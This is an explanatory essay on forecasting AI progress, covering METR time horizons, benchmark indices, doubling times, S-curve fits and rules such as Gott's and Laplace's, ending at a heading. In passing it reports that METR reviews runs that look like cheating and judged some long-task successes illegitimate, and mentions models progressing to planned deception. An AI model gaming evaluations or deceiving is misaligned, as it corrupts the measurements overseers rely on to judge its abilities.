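# Simplified models and conventional assumptions in forecasting AI progress

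## What do forecasters of AI progress simplify, and what makes an assumption conventional?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Forecasters may predict a benchmark score (the share of a fixed test that the best system will get right by some date). They may also predict a capability milestone, such as a system that can replace a company's programmers, or the date it will arrive. Governments, companies and safety researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

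*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) separates the target of a forecast from its indicators, the variables with enough past data to extrapolate. Its example of a successful forecast is from 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could do this because the target and the indicator shared a scale that everybody accepted, which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, lacks. Forecasts also depend on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people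 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Forecasters work from measured trends, structural models and judgement. To use a measured trend, they extend a series of past values, such as test scores by release date. A structural model derives progress from its causes, such as computing power and research labour. Judgement is what experts or practised forecasters believe after weighing arguments that nobody has quantified. Published forecasts often combine all three. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a structural model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its builders set the threshold by extending a measured trend, filled in many parameters with what they call intuitive guesses, and then adjusted the output by judgement.

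### Measures and milestones

The trend they extended is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

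p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, H the 50% time horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at half of four-hour tasks and at 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for four hours; AI agents usually finish much sooner than people do. And the person in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project.

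The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each AI model one score that pools many benchmarks. (Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.) Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They suppose that model m scores on benchmark b

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope particular to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit more, on a benchmark with a slope of 2, gives σ(2), or 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the differences between C and D affect the predicted scores, so the zero and the unit of the scale are free. Epoch pins them down by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150,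 as *Frontier Lag* (2026) records. A reader can picture a four-hour task and cannot picture 150 points; *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the price the index pays for combining so many benchmarks.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains its next system with four times the computing power, using new methods that need a sixth as much computing power for the same result, effective compute rises 24-fold. The sixfold figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a year's algorithmic progress, though the three families of models behind it are consistent with anything from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

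Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who work with it. An engineer who finishes ten days' work in five has an uplift of 2. Calculating uplift from a time horizon also requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand, as one of the time-horizon work's main authors explains in a note for METR (2026).

The AI Futures Project defines two milestones. The Automated Coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In the 2025 model, such a system must match the research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher.

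### Why exponential growth looks like a straight line

A quantity that grows by a constant factor in each period has a fixed doubling time d, the time it takes to double:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), and therefore log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

The right-hand equation is a straight line in t with slope 1/d. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. Its values at six-month intervals are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, which form a curve that keeps getting steeper. The base-2 logarithms of those values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis the points fall on a straight line, and a forecaster can extend the line with a ruler.

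Growth is superexponential if the doubling time gets shorter, and then the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the intervals of 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on add up to 60 months, so the horizon passes every finite length within five years.

Steady growth on one scale can be exponential growth on another. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), with horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score. The best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year, so the horizon multiplies by exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 each year and doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6 ≈ 4.1 months. This is closer to the 4 months in their footnote than to the "around 5 months" in their main text.

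### Bayes' rule, and why nobody can apply it in full

Ideally a forecaster would use all the evidence, and Bayes' rule states how. In odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

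Ho and colleagues built a statistical alarm to detect accelerations in AI progress. On simulated data, it went off falsely 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has just doubled in speed, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If the alarm detects 90% of real accelerations (an illustrative figure) and now goes off, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.38, or 2.37. The posterior odds are 2.37 × 1/4 = 0.59, so the probability of a doubling rises from 20% to 37% (0.59/1.59), which is still less than even.

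For the arrival of AGI, the inputs to that calculation are missing. There are few data points, since only a small number of leading models come out each year and METR's original suite had only about 170 tasks, too few of them long. The pieces of evidence also depend on one another. If a second alarm goes off on a different index, multiplying the odds by 2.37 again raises the probability to 58%, but this is correct only if the two indices err independently. If they share most of their benchmarks, the probability stays near 37%. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem within their own index, where splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight even though the underlying answers are the same. Finally, AGI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often evidence like today's came shortly before an arrival, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks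 resolved forecasts for calibration.

Choosing a prior is no easier. A forecaster who claims ignorance might spread belief evenly over arrival times from one year to a hundred years away, which puts about 9% on arrival within ten years. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time is just as consistent with ignorance, but puts 50% there. The economist John Maynard Keynes objected in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance leads to absurdities. His account of what people do instead fits AI forecasting fairly well, once a few kinds of shortcut are distinguished.

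### Heuristics, simplified models and conventional assumptions

A heuristic is a rule for reaching a judgement that deliberately ignores some of the available information. The AI Futures Project mentions one, inspired by Lindy's law, which is to guess that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's series starts with models from 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule implied that the trend would last about seven more years, regardless of what was known about chips, money or algorithms.

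A simplified model is an explicit description that leaves out things its builder knows exist. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what an AI model can do, but they use one anyway to find out whether the simplest version would be informative. Because they wrote the simplification as a formula, they could also look for where it fails. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

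A conventional assumption is one that a forecaster adopts because it is the accepted default, without estimating it for the case at hand. Whether an assumption is conventional therefore depends on how it got into the forecast. For example, a constant doubling time was an estimate within the range of METR's original data, because METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. There is no data for 2030, and a forecaster who extends the same trend through that year because other forecasters do has adopted a convention.

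Some conventions are nearly harmless. For example, METR averages human working times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make those averages about 25% longer. If that lengthened every horizon by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart would move up with the same slope. With a six-month doubling time, the line would reach a fixed threshold about two months earlier.

Keynes was concerned with larger ones. In Chapter 12 of his book, he asked how investors value a mine or a railway when they know almost nothing about its earnings ten years ahead. He wrote that they follow a convention of assuming that "the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely", unless they have specific reasons to expect a change. They do not believe this, since experience has taught them that it is most unlikely. The convention still steadies the market as long as investors can count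 on one another to keep it, because each then has to worry only about near-term news and can sell before much has happened. But valuations can swing violently on unimportant news because investors have no firm conviction about them. In a follow-up article, *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) added that people who distrust their own judgement try to conform to the majority or the average, which leads to what he called a "conventional judgment". He had remarked in the book that concern for reputation also encourages conformity, since worldly wisdom teaches that it is better "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

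This account needs some care when applied to AI instead of share prices, because "the existing state of affairs" is ambiguous for something that grows. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, distinguishes zeroth-order forecasting, which predicts the average of similar past cases, from first-order forecasting, which projects a pattern of growth. Suppose a time horizon is four hours and has been doubling every six months. Three forecasters could all assume that the present continues and still disagree about the horizon in two years. It will be four hours if the level persists, 64 hours if the growth rate persists, and longer still if a recent shortening of the doubling time continues.

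Forecasters who share an assumption may not have copied it. They may have reached the same estimate from the same data, and only their reasons for choosing it would show which happened. A conventional assumption that turns out to be wrong also does more harm to some people than to others. A forecaster can publish a new date next quarter, as the AI Futures Project tentatively plans to do, but a government that has built a ten-year programme around the old date cannot adjust as easily.

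### Five conventions in AI forecasting

Five assumptions recur often enough to count as defaults, though particular forecasters have examined or dropped some of them.

- Growth continues at a constant rate. The AI Futures Project gives reasons why the time-horizon trend could bend down (limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy) and why it could bend up (AI that speeds up AI research).
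- Benchmarks stand for real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score.
- Parameters are independent. A forecaster with a structural model usually runs it many times with randomly drawn inputs. If two inputs each have a 10% chance of an extreme value, independent draws make both extreme in 1% of runs; if the two always move together, the figure is 10%. The AI Futures Project builds in a correlation between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste, which is part of the reason why its runs with early automation of coding also tend to show faster progress afterwards.
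- Nobody slows down on purpose. Shortages of chips or energy can enter a model as limits on its inputs. A decision by a company or a government to hold back is a different sort of cause, and a trend from years without such decisions carries little information about it.
- A single median sums up the forecast. At the end of 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, the 10th percentile at mid-2027 and the 90th at 2085. The early tail is five years long and the late one more than fifty, and the median on its own conceals both.

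## How does a trend line become a date?

A forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold to turn a time-horizon chart into a date. METR's series supplies the first two, and the AI Futures Project considers it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. All three numbers depend on choices that are not visible in the final date.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

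METR times professionals who have, on average, about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will complete it. The paper suggests that agents fail more because they cannot string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any one step.

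METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Errors in the lengths of long tasks mostly affect the newest models' horizons, so they change the slope of the trend line. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

METR then gives the AI model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results of what it does. The model makes six attempts at each task, and people review the runs that look like cheating. METR fits the logistic curve to the results. Written as odds, the chance of success on a task of length t is (H/t)^β. Suppose a model completes 90% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks, so that its odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 7:

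(H/0.5)^β = 9 and (H/8)^β = 3/7, which give β ≈ 1.10 and H ≈ 3.7 hours

The model does not need to have attempted a 3.7-hour task. No curve exactly matches the results from all 228 tasks, so METR uses the one that fits best. The curve hides differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

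### From horizons to a doubling time

For each model that held the record when it came out, METR next plots the logarithm of its horizon against its release date. It then draws the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. If the base-2 logarithm rises by b per day along the line, the doubling time is 1/b days. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) points out that this step treats each horizon as exact. Yet METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

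All the points affect the slope of a trend line. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. Those two points alone give 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. METR's line for the same period gives one every 131 days, partly because the November 2023 version of GPT-4 still had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, so nearly all the growth came in the last two years.

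The slope of a trend line depends on the year it starts. METR's January table (2026) lists a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Solved for the date t at which the horizon reaches a threshold H, the formula for exponential growth becomes

t = t₀ + d × log₂(H/H₀)

where H₀ is the horizon on the starting date t₀.

If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, it is 31.3 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. Since log₂ 31.3 is 4.97, the horizon has to double about five times to reach it, from 5.3 hours to 10.7, 21, 43, 85 and 171. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes 8.55 doublings.

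| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

One organisation made all of these measurements with one method, yet the dates for the working month still differ by 17 months. The gap grows to two and a half years for the working year, because an error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling. An error in the starting value is added only once, so it shifts both dates by the same number of days. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is between 170 and 729 minutes, the date in the middle row falls between April 2027 and January 2028, and the date for the working year shifts equally.

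The threshold is also a judgement. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. He had also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold is reached a little over six months sooner, because it takes 1.58 (log₂ 3) fewer doublings. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

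### Asking for 80% instead of 50%

Solving the logistic curve for 80% success gives

H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

so a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. A user of the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 5.5, or 2.45 doublings. If the ratio stays the same, the 80% line runs parallel to the 50% line and reaches every threshold 2.45 doublings later. The working month then comes in September 2027, July 2028 or November 2029, depending on the years fitted.

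METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduces METR's chart with a single slope, β, for all models, which makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons constant by construction. Someone who needs near-certain success has much longer to wait. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

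### How the measurements changed

METR's January release added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and changed 53. On the new suite, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because earlier models scored lower and later ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Extrapolating from the old suite, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, would have put a horizon of one working month in March 2028 instead of September 2027. METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It did not remeasure the models from before 2023, so the trend line with a 196-day doubling time combines old and new measurements.

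On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and METR's doubling time since 2023 is now 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. That drop is about a quarter of a doubling, which delays a forecast date by five weeks. The correction mattered much less than the change of tasks.

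The shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails. Suppose a model completes 90% of half-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The two equations then give a horizon of 15 hours. If it completes 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, they give 46 hours. In a suite with 31 long tasks, the difference between 60% and 70% is three tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit in February 2026. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months at 131 days per doubling. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and adds that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate,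 so uncorrected scores would be too high on the longest tasks, which are also the fewest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A working month is ten times that long, so every date in the table is well beyond what the suite could confirm.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can score, but the models did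 worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The numbers are available only second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models complete tasks of about a human working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the 89-day line reaches 40 hours in August 2026, the 131-day line in December 2026 and the 196-day line in June 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the two faster lines were roughly right over ten months and the 196-day line was too slow, as far as horizons from different task suites can be compared. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 110 days, it reaches a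 working month in April 2027.

Forecasters who leaned on the long-run trend had noticed the problem earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the record at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent pace was faster. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her software forecasts much too conservative. A record of about 40 hours in the autumn is at her 80th percentile. (Whether such a horizon carries over to ordinary work is another matter: in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company that makes GPT-6 Astra, by the estimate in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).)

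### Is the line straight?

The dates so far assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month in May 2027 instead of September, and a working year in January 2028 instead of December 2028. It then passes every finite length by June 2029. For a threshold only a few doublings away, the choice between exponential and superexponential growth moves the date by months. The AI Futures Model is much more sensitive to this choice because its thresholds are further off.

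Shorter doubling times in more recent data could reflect either superexponential growth or a single acceleration in 2024 followed by steady growth at the faster pace. METR's three figures show this shortening. So does *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which in August 2025 estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and has less room to grow.

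A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year. So as of the November figure, growth had neither slowed as predicted nor sped up further, which favours a straight line with a kink, at least up to late 2026.

The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In the discussion below tdo's post, another user noted that GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August. He took this as strong evidence against the curve, since a further eightfold rise within the year seemed out of the question. The curve was too early, but only by a few months. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay otherwise highly critical of such projections, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026. Part of the jump comes from the change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's own 50% horizon by half.

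### The levelling-off curve from Wharton

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. If E is the value on the exponential and K the ceiling, the logistic version has the height

h = E / (1 + E/K)

When an S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. At half its ceiling, the inflection point where it stops steepening and starts to flatten, it is below by a factor of two. That gap is one doubling, or a delay of about four months if the doubling time is 131 days. Measurements with an uncertainty interval of 5.3 to 66 hours are too imprecise to reveal it. METR gives a related reason for not fitting an S-curve: when the data cover only the left-hand side, small differences in them lead to very different ceilings. METR also says it has seen no sign of slowing.

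Ge and the Bastanis, two of whom work at the Wharton business school, disputed that in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

where σ is the logistic function and γ the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

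Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve because they minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for a model. The squared error is 25 for GPT-4, with a horizon of about 5 minutes, but almost 30,000 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. In logarithms, the two errors count equally. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose by similar numbers of minutes over 2025, forming a roughly straight line that matches the middle of an S-curve.

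A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which here was June 2025. METR's records on either side of that date were 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the curve's ceiling was around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data used to fit the curve, had 289 minutes on the same suite, though its interval extended below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then had 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. METR's 89-day exponential line was also too low, giving between nine and ten hours for that month.

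Ge and colleagues also built a model in which a system's horizon is its base capability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly each time a component flattens, and finally levels off. With four equal components, the growth rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Keeping the growth rate up requires new components as the old ones flatten. On this view, anyone who extends the straight line on METR's chart is assuming that breakthroughs will keep supplying new components at about the usual pace.

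This two-part model departs from METR's exponential only after July 2026, so there has been little time to test it. The November update, in which growth was still exponential, is mild evidence against it. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that a dozen or so points can support very different curves. Their own S-curve had the same weakness, since it had the smallest error of the five curves they compared but still mispredicted the next models.

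### Bends that forecasters called too early, and bends that came

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton curve first among forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. Second are official energy forecasts, which predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, though it continued at the same rate. Third are the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept predicting that the fall would slow. Alexander accepts that no process grows forever, but he argues that this doesn't show when growth will slow, and that people tend to place the slowdown at the moment they happen to be looking.

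Other trends did flatten. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, each with its own limit. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for another, and the record still stands. Epidemics flatten when they run out of people to infect. World population grew at an increasing rate until the 1960s and has since risen in a nearly straight line.

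Alexander chose his three cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they cannot show how often such forecasters are wrong. Even a complete list could mislead. If a trend lasts 20 years and somebody announces its end every year, 19 of the 20 announcements are wrong, even though the trend does end. We should therefore expect a long record of failed predictions for any long trend. That record is a good reason to distrust a predicted bend based only on the feeling that growth has gone on for too long, but not to dismiss one based on a known limit. Alexander would largely agree, since he says that the best method is to understand the process. For example, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation of engines. For AI, he asks anyone who predicts a bend either to model the causes or to accept a default for people who know nothing about them.

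### How long do trends last?

His default is Lindy's law, under which a trend should last about as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument that makes the rule exact. Suppose a trend lasts L years in all, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). Therefore

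P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

For a trend that is seven years old, the chance of lasting at least one more year is 7/8, or 88%. The chance of lasting two more is 78%, so the chance of ending within two years is 22%, the figure Alexander gives. The chance of lasting seven more years is 50%, and the chance of lasting 63 more is 10%. These probabilities fall so slowly that the average remaining life is infinite, so "as long again" can only be the median.

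In the worked example, the trend since 2019 was 6.8 years old in November 2025 and needed to last another 2.7 years to reach the working month. The rule gives it a 72% chance of doing so. The trend since 2024 was 1.9 years old and needed to last another 1.2 years, for which the rule gives a 61% chance. The faster trend leads to an earlier date but is less likely to last until then. The rule doesn't determine which trend to use, so choosing T means making the same choice of starting year that moved the date by 17 months.

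Gott's rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. People study METR's chart because the growth has been spectacular, and if such growth attracts most attention shortly before it ends, the rule overestimates how long the trend will last. In Bayesian terms, the rule corresponds to a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of the trend's total life, which is one of several ways to represent ignorance. The rule also covers only whether the trend ends. A trend that ends because AI has begun to speed up AI research counts the same as one that ends because the money has run out, although the working month would come sooner in the first case and later in the second.

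Most forecasters know more than the rule assumes. Alexander reports that those who have studied the inputs think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, partly by building more data centres. If they are right, the chance that the trend ends within two years is below 22%. The rule does not account for this information, but forecasters who have it should use it.

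## How can anyone forecast with almost no data?

A trend line requires a series of past measurements, but the only data on the arrival of AGI is that it has not happened yet. Forecasters still estimate the probability of such events, either from cases that seem similar or from how long the event has gone without happening.

### The recent past as a forecast

In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the notes to a forecasting course, Jacob Steinhardt teaches zeroth-order forecasting, which uses the recent past as a guide to the near future. In his example, a student thinks through each problem of a homework assignment and expects to need seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. Steinhardt advises averaging the last three to five similar cases instead. That average already includes the delays that people leave out of their plans.

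Averaging recent years works for quantities that change slowly. Steinhardt lists US deportations up to 2016 and asks for the number in 2018, which was 337,287. The average of the last three years in his list is about 354,000, which is 5% too high, and the average of the last five is about 382,000, which is 13% too high. The method would have done worse for arrests at the border, which vary much more from year to year.

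Assuming that things will stay the same works badly when something is growing fast. In February 2020 most people expected the end of March to look like the middle of February, and extending the trend in the latest Covid case numbers would have given them a better forecast. But trends can mislead too. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate the company would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035. Here Steinhardt would rather bet on the economy staying roughly as it is. Anyone forecasting whether AI will soon do most jobs also has to choose between extending a fast trend in one quantity and assuming that another, which has long been stable, will stay that way.

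Zeroth-order forecasts of AI progress often use the average gap between past breakthroughs. CeSIA gives three to four years as an example. If breakthroughs come at random with an average gap of 3.5 years, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/3.5), or 44%, however long ago the last one was. The forecaster still has to decide which events count as breakthroughs, and a stricter standard makes the average gap longer.

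A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to guide a forecast. To estimate how soon a new AI capability might become dangerous, CeSIA suggests looking at how quickly language models progressed from basic text to planned deception, how quickly nuclear technology was put to military use, and how quickly CRISPR gene editing spread beyond the laboratory. It suggests the answer might be two to five years. Three cases this different can't support a precise estimate, and someone who thinks AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons would choose different ones. *The Inner Game of Forecasting*, a reading from Steinhardt's course, treats such estimates as one "voice" among many in a final forecast.

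### Laplace's rule of succession

You need at least two past events to calculate an average gap. AI research began as a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The observed frequency of success was 0/64, but that doesn't mean the chance for the following year was zero.

Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a problem of this kind in the 18th century, when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen. Suppose that every trial (here, every year) has the same unknown chance q of success, and spread belief evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Bayes' rule weights each value of q by that probability, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

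∫ q(1 − q)^n dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the same rule using billiard balls. Somebody rolls a ball, marks where it stops, and counts each later ball as a success if it stops left of the mark. If n later balls have all stopped to the right, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the n + 2 gaps, counting the two ends, and only one gap is left of the mark, so the chance of a success is 1/(n + 2).

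After 64 failures the rule gives 1/66 for the next year. For a run of m further years, the chance that all of them fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 this is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI.

That figure deserves little trust, because the formula starts out far too optimistic. With n = 0 it gives 1/2, so somebody who applied it in 1956 would have put 50% on AGI within a year and 91% on AGI within ten. People already knew then that few ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. The initial optimism still makes the estimate too high after 64 failures.

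The early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. The 91% becomes 99% if a trial lasts a month, and 83% if it lasts two years. By 2020 the unit hardly matters, since months and years both give 20% for 2036. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the corrected chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(n + m), whatever the unit, which is Gott's rule again. The early forecasts are still too optimistic, since the chance of success in the coming year approaches 100% as n approaches zero.

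Laplace's even spread of belief also gives zero probability to AGI being impossible. The chance of m more failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the rule makes AGI certain to arrive eventually. It likewise gives zero probability to the sun always rising, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes as apparently counterintuitive. Arbital argues that even in Laplace's time, "always" and "never" deserved extra prior probability.

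### Starting from a lower chance

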